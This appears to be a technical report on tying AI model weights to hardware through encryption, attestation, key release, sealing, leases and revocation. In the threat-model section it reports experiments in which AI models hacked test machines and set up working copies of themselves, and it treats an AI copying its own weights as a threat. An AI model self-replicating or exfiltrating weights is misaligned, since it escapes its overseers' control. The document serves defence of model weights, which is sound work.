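# Tying AI models to hardware: encrypted weights, leased keys, revocation and their limits

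## What does it mean to tie an AI model to a machine?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its architecture specifies how a computer multiplies and adds them. Together they make up the whole model. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model on any suitable computer and make more copies.

To tie a model to a machine, the model owner encrypts the weights and arranges for only approved hardware to receive the decryption key. The model owner is the party that holds the rights to the weights and sets the conditions for their use. The permission may last for a limited time, and the model owner may withdraw it early. The operator is the party that runs the machine, often with physical access to it. The model owner and operator can be the same company. When they are not, the model owner wants to let someone else use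 the model without handing it over.

### A licence and a lock

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes (TB). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 TB, so the download is almost entirely weights. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic), according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Anyone who can afford that hardware can run K3 without asking permission. By 27 July OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers of K3.

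Moonshot's licence requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. The requirement applies to businesses that sell access to models as a service and whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months. But the model files run just as well without a signed agreement.

A legal licence of this kind is enforced only after a breach, and the model owner has to learn of the breach, find the party responsible and persuade a court with jurisdiction over that party. A technical lock acts earlier, keeping the weights unreadable until the machine meets the conditions, but it can enforce only the terms that a machine can check. Hardware can establish which chip it is and which software it has loaded, but not the yearly revenue of the company that bought it. A model owner who uses a lock therefore still needs a contract for the other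 terms.

*OML*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes the usual choice as between closed models, which users can reach only over the internet, and openly distributed models, which the owner can neither control nor easily charge for. It proposes a model that anyone can download but that runs only with cryptographic permission.

### A large file and a small key

Encryption makes such a lock conceivable because it replaces the problem of guarding a large model with that of guarding a small key. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1 TB. The data key, the secret that encrypts and decrypts the weights, can be 32 bytes long, some thirty billion times smaller. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on devices outside the data centre, encrypts each model with the standard cipher AES and a random key of 32 bytes (256 bits). There are 2<sup>256</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>77</sup>,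 possible keys, so a thief who has only the encrypted file has no realistic chance of guessing the right one.

The encrypted file can then travel over ordinary networks and sit in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) accepts weaker protection for stored encrypted weights than for the place where a machine decrypts them. It still treats the encrypted copy as having some value, since a thief can keep it and wait for somebody to leak the key or break the cipher.

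The drawback of this convenience is that a key is much easier to smuggle out than the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts the size of the weights among the defender's two main advantages, along with the fact that a model's traffic is largely predictable. Sending a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, which gives a defender a fair chance of noticing. A data key fits in a single network packet or on a scrap of paper. Once a thief has the encrypted file, the size of the weights no longer protects them, and the scheme depends on keeping the 32-byte key from ever appearing where the wrong person can read it.

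### At rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) sets out the three states of data that computer security distinguishes. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is being processed. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states, because a model's weights can be stored and sent without being decrypted.

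Running a model to get an answer, called inference, consists mostly of multiplying the weights by other numbers, so the processor needs their actual values. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) calculates that a machine running a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, reads about 38 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. Without special protection, the readable weights stay in memory for as long as the service is running. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that common serving software places them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which improves speed but also makes the weights easier to find for anyone searching the memory.

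Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this, because it allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference requires. So some part of the machine has to decrypt the weights, and the practical questions are which part does this and who else can look inside it.

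### The parts of the scheme

Every scheme starts from a root of trust. The US standards institute NIST defines this in its glossary entry *Hardware root of trust* as an "inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information". The trust is inherent because nothing beneath this component checks it, and everything above relies on it. In *Tessera*, the root of trust rests on a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and that no software can read out.

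A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data unreadable to the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, says a TEE should prevent outsiders from viewing data in use, altering it, or altering the code that processes it. Many TEEs rely on an encryption engine, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as encrypting data before storing it in memory and decrypting it only when a computation needs it. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. Accelerators do most of a model's arithmetic, so the protected area has to include them too, and some recent NVIDIA GPUs have built-in support for this.

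A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and settings that a machine has loaded. Changing even one byte of the software changes the fingerprint. The model owner can calculate the expected value for an approved program in advance. The measurement only identifies the program, so an approved program with a flaw that could leak the weights will still match.

Attestation lets a remote party learn the measurement. The hardware signs a statement identifying the chip and the measurements it holds, using an attestation key that never leaves the hardware. The checker first sends a fresh challenge, which the signed statement must contain, so that the machine cannot reuse an old statement from when it was in an acceptable state. In most schemes the checker is a key broker, a service that compares the attestation with the model owner's policy and then releases or refuses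 the data key.

Sealing means encrypting a secret so that only one device, in one software state, can decrypt it. A machine can seal its data key to itself and read it again after a restart without contacting the key broker again. Decryption fails if somebody copies the sealed key to another machine or starts the same machine with different software.

A lease is permission to use a key until a set time or for a set number of uses, after which the operator must renew it. Revocation withdraws permission before it expires. The model owner may revoke one customer's access, for instance after a breach of contract. Whoever checks attestations can also stop accepting a compromised attestation key, and the Consortium says an attestation scheme must make this possible. Rollback, which means returning a machine to an earlier stored state or to older firmware, can defeat both leases and revocation because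 an expiry date, a use count or a security fix may no longer apply.

### Three settings

A model owner that runs its own data centre still has reason to tie the weights to the hardware, because it cannot fully trust its own network or all of its own staff. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five levels of security, the top two of which should withstand state-sponsored thieves. For those two levels, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends TEEs where they are available, with the encryption key generated and kept inside. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank work on AI security by importance. It ranks confidential computing, the general name for protecting data in use with TEEs, fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware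 module for weights eighth.

When a model runs on a customer's or a cloud company's servers, the interests of its maker and the customer can conflict. A bank or a hospital may want a proprietary model but refuse to send its records to the model's maker, while the maker refuses to hand over the weights. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this situation. The weights arrive encrypted, and the protected workload can read them only after a key-release service has verified the hardware and software. The model owner keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code. The customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go, and what the system may log. According to NVIDIA, which makes the hardware, access over the internet protects the model owner's property, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock,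 Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report, describes a similar example in which an encrypted model analyses sample health data inside a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud.

The remaining setting is a phone, laptop or other device in the user's hands. Vinjam and Narukulla want AI companies to ship weights to such devices like any other software, with a hardware-bound licence so that nobody can move them to a second device. *Tessera* describes a detailed method in which each chip has its own public and private keys. The developer encrypts the data key with the chip's public key, so only that chip can recover it. The developer also includes a hash of the application, so that other programs on the same phone cannot use the model.

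Devices spend years out of the model owner's sight, and many are offline for long stretches, which makes it harder to renew a lease or deliver a revocation. Their protected area also has to share hardware with the ordinary operating system. For this reason, TZ-LLM, which *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes, splits the driver for the phone's neural processor between the protected area and the operating system.

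### Who might take the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a remote thief who has broken into the server over a network and can read the weights there. The thief has no physical access, so the weights have to leave through the server's own connection. Encrypting the stored file doesn't help, because the thief reads the weights after they have been decrypted. A trusted execution environment (TEE) might help, provided the thief controls only the software outside it.

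A cloud administrator can read unprotected weights without breaking in. The job includes administering the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) and the host operating system, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists both among the places from which a privileged party can read these weights. TEEs on servers are most clearly useful against this adversary.

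Someone with an insider's access at the model owner can often bypass the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and, with one edit to the key management service's policy, gains permission to decrypt the weights anywhere. A dishonest employee with the same rights could do the same. Training is another weak point, because unless it also takes place inside a TEE, the weights exist in readable form before they are encrypted. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider denying even the model owner access to the weights from the start of training.

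The AI system itself may also copy its weights. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether five leading models could replicate themselves. They found no credible threat yet, though the models managed many of the component steps. That finding is now out of date, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models broke into vulnerable test machines and set up working copies there, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeding in 81% of attempts. Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, so the experiment measured the spread of a readable file and did not test encryption. An AI system that could reach only its encrypted weights could copy the file but not run it elsewhere, while one that worked as an engineer, with rights over the key policy, would be in the same position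 as the insider.

The remaining threat is the machine's owner, who has the hardware on the premises, as much time as needed and the right to open the case. The central difficulty is that the machine must be able to read the weights without letting its owner read them. The encrypted weights, the processor and, while the model runs, the data key are all in the same box, and only the chip's construction protects them from the owner. Traditional computer security treats a machine's owner as trusted, but the Consortium lists the infrastructure owner, and anyone else with physical access, among the parties a TEE may have to keep out.

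It can keep them out only to a degree. The Consortium expects TEEs to address simple physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, but generally not long, invasive attacks on the processor itself. It aims to ensure that an attack is not "economically or logically viable", and concedes that absolute security does not exist and that a nation state may weigh the economics differently. Bartock and colleagues claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation", on a platform with current patches and a valid attestation. Protection that works by making attacks uneconomical may be enough for a phone's dictation model but not for weights that a government wants.

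## How does a decryption key reach only an approved machine?

A model owner can either lock the data key to a machine in advance, so that only one chip can open it, or keep the key elsewhere and send it each time the machine proves what it is and which software it is running. Locking the key in advance suits phones and other devices that are often offline. For servers, NVIDIA, Anthropic and the confidential computing company OPAQUE have published designs that send the key on request.

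### Locking a key to one device

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can keep a secret and record which software the machine has started. Phones often have a similar component called a secure element. The TPM keeps its record in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend them, by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

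where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. At start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and extends a register with the result, a process called measured boot. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they ran. If someone replaces the bootloader, the register ends up with a different value, and no program that runs later can bring back the expected one.

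To seal a data key, the TPM encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip and records the register values required to decrypt it. Some processors can seal secrets without a TPM. The security company CENSUS studied Intel's processors on Google's cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Each of these chips contains a unique root seal key that nobody keeps a copy of, and protected programs can use a related key to store data between restarts.

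A TPM protects the data key only until it releases the key to the operating system, which keeps it in ordinary memory, where the machine's owner can search for it. If the owner is the adversary, sealing must be combined with a TEE.

A software update changes the register values, after which the TPM will not decrypt the key. While the old software is still running, the operator therefore has to decrypt the key and seal it again to the values that the new software will produce. A TPM can also accept any set of values that a named party has signed, which lets a model owner approve an update without visiting each machine. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* lists the expected values for each software and firmware release for the company's systems, but only for registers that hold the same value on every machine. The others vary with hardware and configuration, so anyone who seals a key to them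 has to record their values on each machine.

If the machine breaks, its sealed copy of the key is lost, because no other chip can decrypt it. The model owner needs to have kept the original key and must now send it to a replacement machine it has never dealt with. To do that safely, the owner has to check the new machine remotely.

### Sending the key on request

With attested release, a key broker holds the data key, and the machine requests it at each start. Unless the policy names individual chips, the operator can replace or add machines of an approved type without re-encrypting the weights, because each new machine produces its own attestation and receives the key if it meets the policy.

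An update now requires a change to the policy. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* (CVM means confidential virtual machine), any change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers or inference server alters the measurements, and someone must record and approve the new ones before the production keys are available again. The change-control table in NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* applies a similar rule to the host's firmware. A routine security patch installed without warning may therefore stop the model from starting.

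NVIDIA also advises keeping the values for the previous version of the image so that the operator can go back to it. But if the policy still accepts an old enclave (a TEE together with the program inside it) that has a known flaw, an attacker may start it, take it over and use it to decrypt the weights, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The model owner can keep old measurements on file, but it has to remove them from the approved list once a flaw becomes known.

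Attested release also makes every start depend on the broker. If the key management system is down, NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the workload to stop with an error. A sealed key works without a network, but the model owner has little control over it afterwards. An operator can combine the two methods by obtaining the key through attestation once and sealing it for later restarts. The machine can then restart during an outage, but the owner can no longer prevent a restart by refusing to release the key.

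### One launch from start to finish

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture describes a company that runs a proprietary model on servers it controls. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model owner first builds and signs a guest image, the complete software for the confidential virtual machine. The image contains little beyond the inference server, the GPU libraries and a program that collects attestation evidence, and it allows no remote login. The owner encrypts the weights, writes a key-release policy, and then uploads the policy and the data key to a key management system (KMS) on the customer's premises. The KMS includes the key broker.

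The operator sets up the firmware and the host operating system, switches the GPUs into confidential mode and launches the image. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives one configuration the company has validated, a Dell server with two 64-core AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs have about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, which is too little for Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights. The owner of a model that large would need several such machines, and each would have to attest.

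The encrypted weights can come inside the image, from attached storage or over the network after start-up. At this stage the virtual machine is running but cannot read them. The verifier, which checks evidence for the key broker, sends a nonce (a random number that it will accept only once). Software in the virtual machine then collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPUs, together with the guest measurements, and ties it all to that nonce.

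CENSUS explains that an Intel processor produces the CPU evidence in two steps. The virtual machine first obtains a report that only the same physical machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then signs the report in a form that outsiders can verify. The signed statement, or quote, includes measurements of the Intel module that runs confidential virtual machines and of the guest's initial firmware. Four registers record what the guest loaded afterwards, much as a TPM's registers do. The guest can also fill a 64-byte field, where it puts the nonce or a hash that includes it.

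The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which it expects an approved machine to produce. CENSUS tested whether an outsider can calculate these values in advance. Its engineers built an image from a standard release of Ubuntu Linux, launched it on Google's cloud and compared the quote with their own predictions. One of the four registers matched exactly, and a tool from Google reproduced the measurement of the guest firmware. They did not calculate the hardest register to reproduce, because its contents vary with events during start-up. A model owner can therefore predict much of the evidence, but may have to copy the rest from a trusted trial launch.

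If the evidence passes, the key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the data key to the virtual machine over a secure channel. NVIDIA's validated setup splits this work between two products from the security company Fortanix. One checks the evidence and issues the virtual machine a certificate, and the other stores the data key and releases it under the approved policy. The inference service starts accepting requests only after the virtual machine has decrypted the weights in protected memory.

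### The release rule and the attacks it stops

The broker's decision is a conjunction, meaning that every condition must hold:

release the key ⇔ genuine ∧ fresh ∧ approved ∧ GPU protected ∧ unrevoked ∧ bound ∧ permitted

A machine that fails one of these conditions is left with an encrypted file.

| Condition | What the verifier or broker checks | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The signatures lead back to the chip makers' root certificates | Ordinary software imitates a protected machine |
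| Fresh | The evidence contains the nonce just issued | The operator replays evidence recorded before altering the machine |
| Approved | The measurements match the reference values | A modified inference server copies the weights to disk |
| GPU protected | The GPU's evidence shows confidential mode switched on | The weights go to a GPU whose memory the host can read |
| Unrevoked | The certificates and firmware are still acceptable | The operator returns to firmware with a known flaw |
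| Bound | The signed evidence names the public key that will protect the reply | One machine obtains the data key with another machine's evidence |
| Permitted | The policy still allows this requester to have this key | A former customer starts an otherwise valid machine |

Binding stops an attack that is harder to see because the evidence is genuine. Suppose an operator has one approved machine and one with altered software. The altered machine asks for the data key, receives a nonce and passes it to the approved machine, then gives the broker the evidence that the approved machine returns. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match.

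To prevent this, the software on the approved machine creates a new key pair when it starts and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into the free field of the quote. The broker encrypts the data key with the public key identified in the evidence, so the altered machine can still intercept the reply but cannot read it.

NVIDIA lists failures for operators to trigger deliberately in their own setup, such as launching an unapproved image, changing the number of virtual processors, leaving a GPU out of confidential mode or letting the verification data expire. The virtual machine should not receive the key in any of these cases. An operator that tests only successful launches could miss a verifier that approves everything.

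The rule also gives little protection if someone can get the key another way, such as by editing the KMS policy, as described earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see a similar danger in debugging modes. A policy that lets an enclave decrypt the weights in debug mode probably also lets someone decrypt them outside the TEE.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

To reach a GPU, which is a separate chip, the weights have to leave the processor's protected memory and cross the machine. NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications of how its GPUs handle this transfer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the mechanism in the H100 from patents, talks and experiments with the open part of NVIDIA's driver.

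During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU. At start-up, the GPU measures its early code and certain security fuses, derives an attestation key from these measurements, and uses that key to sign reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

A verifier follows this chain of five certificates and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because the one in the chain comes from the driver, which an attacker may have altered. It then compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference files for that version of the driver and firmware.

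The wires between the processor and the GPU are exposed to the machine's owner, so everything confidential that crosses them has to be encrypted. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different directions and kinds of traffic. To load the model, the virtual machine encrypts the weights for the GPU and places them in a staging buffer, which is memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into a protected region that can take up around 90% of its own memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a direct encrypted link that lets some newer machines do without the buffer, provided the processor, the GPU and any switch between them all support it.

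The weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. That memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside. A firewall blocks the host from reaching the memory. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the space that holds the control registers, on one H100 in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers found no public documentation explaining all of these registers. They called on NVIDIA to explain them. The exposed registers may not leak anything, but outsiders cannot rule out a leak.

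The virtual machine needs the weights in readable form before it can encrypt them for the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. Intel (2026) likewise states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. A broker that checked only GPU evidence could send the key to a virtual machine whose memory the host can read, and one that checked only CPU evidence could approve a machine whose GPU is in ordinary mode.

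Intel's attestation service gives the model owner one signed result covering both the CPU and the GPUs. Its client software collects evidence from the virtual machine and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU evidence, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU evidence. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay.

The same nonce in both reports shows that both chips answered the same request, but not that they are connected, because an operator could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another rack. The driver inside the virtual machine has to link the two chips. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* stresses that the driver must be official because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. The driver is part of the measured image, so if the CPU measurements match, the model owner knows that approved software is choosing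 the GPU and encrypting the weights for it.

### A policy file for each model

NVIDIA's architecture sets the conditions for releasing a key in the configuration of a particular broker. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification released in September 2026, puts them in a file that accompanies the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

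The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must present. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it. A customer can read it to see exactly which software the two have approved.

The broker stores the identity of the manifest it has accepted for the model and ignores any other manifest that a requester supplies. Checking for valid signatures would not be enough, because an attacker could write a manifest with lax conditions and sign it with its own keys.

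The exchange follows the release rule described above. The broker issues a single-use challenge. The machine returns CPU evidence, and GPU evidence if the manifest requires it, bound to that challenge and to a temporary public key. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The specification also requires the machine to renew its permission at set intervals.

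Siddique also ran the public example, which makes two requests that differ only in the measurement they report. The first request reported the approved measurement and received a key. The second reported the measurement of a modified serving program, and the broker refused it because the manifest did not list that measurement. The example tests only the decision logic, because the broker and machine run as ordinary software on one computer, the evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder.

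The 91 conformance tests have a similar scope. They are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and cover the signatures on manifests, the release decision, the handling of keys on the running machine and the records of models derived from other models. All 91 pass on OPAQUE's own reference software, but the certificates behind the CPU evidence are synthetic, and the tests skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not independent certification. Developers can use the tests to check whether a new broker applies the rules correctly, which is useful for a format that several companies are supposed to implement, but the tests do not establish whether a particular server protects a model owner's weights.

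According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE has also run the protocol on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This lets others confirm that the program they run comes from the published source code, but not that the code is secure. Even a correct broker would accept evidence signed with an attestation key that an attacker had extracted from a chip.

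### A loader that holds no secrets

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design that uses the same kind of exchange, with more attention to the program that receives the key and to where the key is kept. The program in the enclave is a general-purpose loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them, loads the model and runs it. The loader's image contains none of the model owner's secrets, because anyone who obtained the image could take it apart and find them. One loader can then serve many models and rarely needs to change, so there are fewer new measurements to approve.

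The enclave has no network connection of its own. It communicates through a tunnel to programs on the host, which fetch the encrypted weights and pass messages to the KMS. Because the host can read and alter whatever passes through the tunnel, the enclave encrypts its connection to the KMS. The enclave sends an attestation containing a temporary public key, and the KMS encrypts the data key with that public key before sending it back.

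A common refinement is envelope encryption. The data key travels with the weights in encrypted form, and the KMS holds only the second key needed to decrypt it. The enclave sends the encrypted data key with its attestation, and the KMS returns the data key encrypted so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

Somebody has to verify that the loader does not leak the weights, as it must not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code and to have assurance that the compiled program matches that source, since whoever builds it could add a hidden way to copy data out. One way to get this assurance is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program and can compare it with the one in use. Alternatively, the parties can analyse the compiled program or use one that a third party has already built and vouched for. NVIDIA's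 *Trust & Threat Model*, by contrast, treats signed and measured software as enough for most agreements and leaves source review and reproducible builds to high-assurance deployments.

The difference matters less for the weights in NVIDIA's architecture, because the model owner builds the guest image and so knows what the program will do with its model. The customer has more reason to ask for an audit, since the same program reads the customer's data. If a cloud company builds the loader instead, the model owner needs the audit.

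Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare several places for the KMS:

- A KMS from the cloud company that also hosts the model is the most convenient, and some of these services can check enclave attestations themselves. But the cloud company can physically reach the system that decides who may decrypt the weights.
- A KMS on the model owner's own machine avoids this. The owner then has to build it securely, protect its connection over an outside network and check attestations correctly, and a mistake in that last step could let an attacker's program pass as the approved one.
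- A KMS inside the enclave keeps the key within the TEE from the moment of its creation, as RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, however, so the KMS may have to keep the key in encrypted memory and run without interruption.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. Since a server needs the data key mainly at start-up, the KMS could stay disconnected for most of the time the model is in use. The drawback is that a server that crashes at night may have to wait until somebody connects the KMS.

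### What the model owner still has to trust

Every check in the release rule ultimately depends on a signature backed by keys that the chip makers control. Intel certifies each processor's attestation key with a private key that only Intel can use. CENSUS notes that Intel could therefore certify a different attestation key, and it advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on an attestation service's verdict. This protects against a careless or dishonest service, but not against an attestation key that Intel had certified for a fake machine, because whoever held that key could sign the measurements the customer expected. CENSUS does not suggest that Intel has done this, but the protocol would not reveal it.

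NVIDIA has an even larger role in checking its own products. It makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them with the evidence. A customer can run a local verifier through Intel's service, but Intel says this still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. A site without an internet connection has to store the reference values in advance.

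The firmware is mostly closed source, so a matching measurement shows outsiders that the GPU is running a version NVIDIA approved, but not what that version does. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk assigned GPU attestation to one security processor on the chip, while the company's patents assigned it to another. They consider the difference harmless because both processors lie inside the trusted area, but researchers who have to work out from patents which component signs the evidence are poorly placed to find errors in it. The cloud companies' software has the same problem. CENSUS could reproduce the measurement of Google's guest firmware, but part of the firmware's source code remained closed.

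The model owner also has to trust whoever runs the key broker and sets its reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has an edition for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers. In that edition, the operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software register the reference values. The operator is not supposed to see the weights, so the model owner has good reason to inspect these values before relying on them.

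The location of the KMS raises the same difficulty. NVIDIA's flow places it on the customer's premises, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever hosts a KMS protected only by software rules can technically decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's solution is to let the model owner control the key policy, even where the customer runs the machines. This works only if the customer cannot bypass the policy on a system on its own premises, for instance because the key sits in tamper-resistant hardware or the broker runs in its own TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt the weights, so that the owner can trace an unintended release.

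## How can access expire on a machine its owner controls?

A data key is a string of bytes with no built-in expiry. Once the key broker has sent it to a machine, the broker cannot take it back, and the key will still decrypt the weights in ten years. An expired password stops working because another system rejects it, but a machine that already holds the data key can use it without outside approval. The machine itself therefore has to enforce the expiry.

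The program inside the TEE enforces the lease. It repeatedly checks a clock against the expiry time. When the lease runs out, it stops answering requests and erases its secrets. The operator cannot swap in a program that skips the check, because the broker would not send it the key. But the model owner has to review the expiry code before approving the program, because a faulty check could let the program keep the key indefinitely.

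When the lease expires, the program has to erase the readable weights as well as the key, because a server that has loaded the model no longer needs the key to run it. It also has to erase any copies of the weights it made while loading them. If the machine saved a sealed copy of the key on its disk so that it could restart without the broker, the program must check the lease again before using that copy.

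Under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, software that misses a required renewal must stop serving and wipe the key. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique leaves deployers to connect this rule to the code that answers requests and to find a suitable clock. Siddique also warns that a change of state in the Python code does not prove that the key has been erased from memory. The specification is still a developer preview, according to Help Net Security.

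### A 24-hour lease

Suppose a broker grants 24-hour leases and each machine renews every 12 hours. Each renewal replaces the time left on the old lease with a new 24 hours. The machine's clock may be wrong by up to 5 minutes.

Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and is renewed every 12, and the model owner stops renewing it. A machine that has just renewed has 24 hours left, and one that was about to renew has 12. If the owner stops at a random moment, use continues for 18 hours on average. A clock that is 5 minutes slow raises the worst case to 24 hours and 5 minutes.

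The operator benefits from the same margin. Whenever the broker fails, the machine has at least 12 hours left, so it always survives an outage of up to 12 hours if it keeps trying to renew. (A clock that is 5 minutes fast takes 5 minutes off this.)

For a lease of length L, renewed at intervals of R, with a clock error of at most e:

use continues for between L − R and L, on average L − R/2, and at worst L + e

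the machine always survives an outage of L − R

After a decision to revoke access, the shortest time until it expires equals the longest outage the machine is sure to survive, because a program inside the TEE cannot reliably tell a refusal from an outage. If the broker sends an explicit refusal, a well-behaved program would stop at its next attempt to renew, within 12 hours. But the operator controls the network and can discard the refusal, so the model owner can count only on the expiry.

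| Lease | Renewed every | Use continues for | Average | Outage always survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23.5 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days |

These figures leave out the clock error. A one-hour lease cuts the average delay from 18 hours to 45 minutes, but a broker outage of just over half an hour can stop the model, and an outage of an hour stops every machine that depends on that broker. Each machine also has to renew 48 times a day instead of twice. Renewing a 24-hour lease every hour helps machines keep running through outages, but it lengthens the average delay because each machine nearly always has a fresh lease.

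Designers of distributed file systems faced the same trade-off long ago. A review of the paper *Leases* explains that shorter leases speed up recovery after a failure but increase traffic and waiting. Administrators of ordinary licensed software face it too. One, who blogs as terenceluk (2021), kept the lease on NVIDIA's graphics software at a day rather than cutting it to an hour, in case the licence server failed.

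### When the broker does not answer

If the lease runs out during a network outage, the program can either stop or keep running. A model owner who distrusts the operator has to make it stop, because otherwise the operator could keep using the model forever by unplugging a network cable. Honest customers therefore also lose access when an outage outlasts the lease, which may seriously disrupt a hospital that uses the model in its daily work.

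A grace period is a common compromise. Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a small draft specification for digital permissions in general, puts a time-limited "stale" state between valid and expired. In this state, the holder must synchronise with the issuer before getting access, but the verifier doesn't reject the holder outright.

If a model runs on an untrusted machine, a grace period in which the program answers requests as usual only lengthens the lease. Six hours of grace would raise the worst case in the example to 30 hours and 5 minutes. A grace period makes more sense if the program behaves differently during it, for instance by warning the operator and finishing current jobs but accepting no new ones.

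### Where trusted time comes from

The operator of a server can normally set its clock. If a program used the system clock to enforce a 24-hour lease, the operator could extend the lease for as long as they kept turning the clock back. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists bypassing credential expiry among attacks on time.

Confidential virtual machines have the best protection against clock tampering. Intel and AMD processors contain a time-stamp counter, a register that rises at a fixed rate. In Intel's confidential virtual machines, according to Bettinger and colleagues, the processor detects a hypervisor that shifts the counter while the virtual machine is not running, and raises an error when the machine resumes. In AMD's, the hypervisor can change its own counter without affecting the steady count inside each virtual machine.

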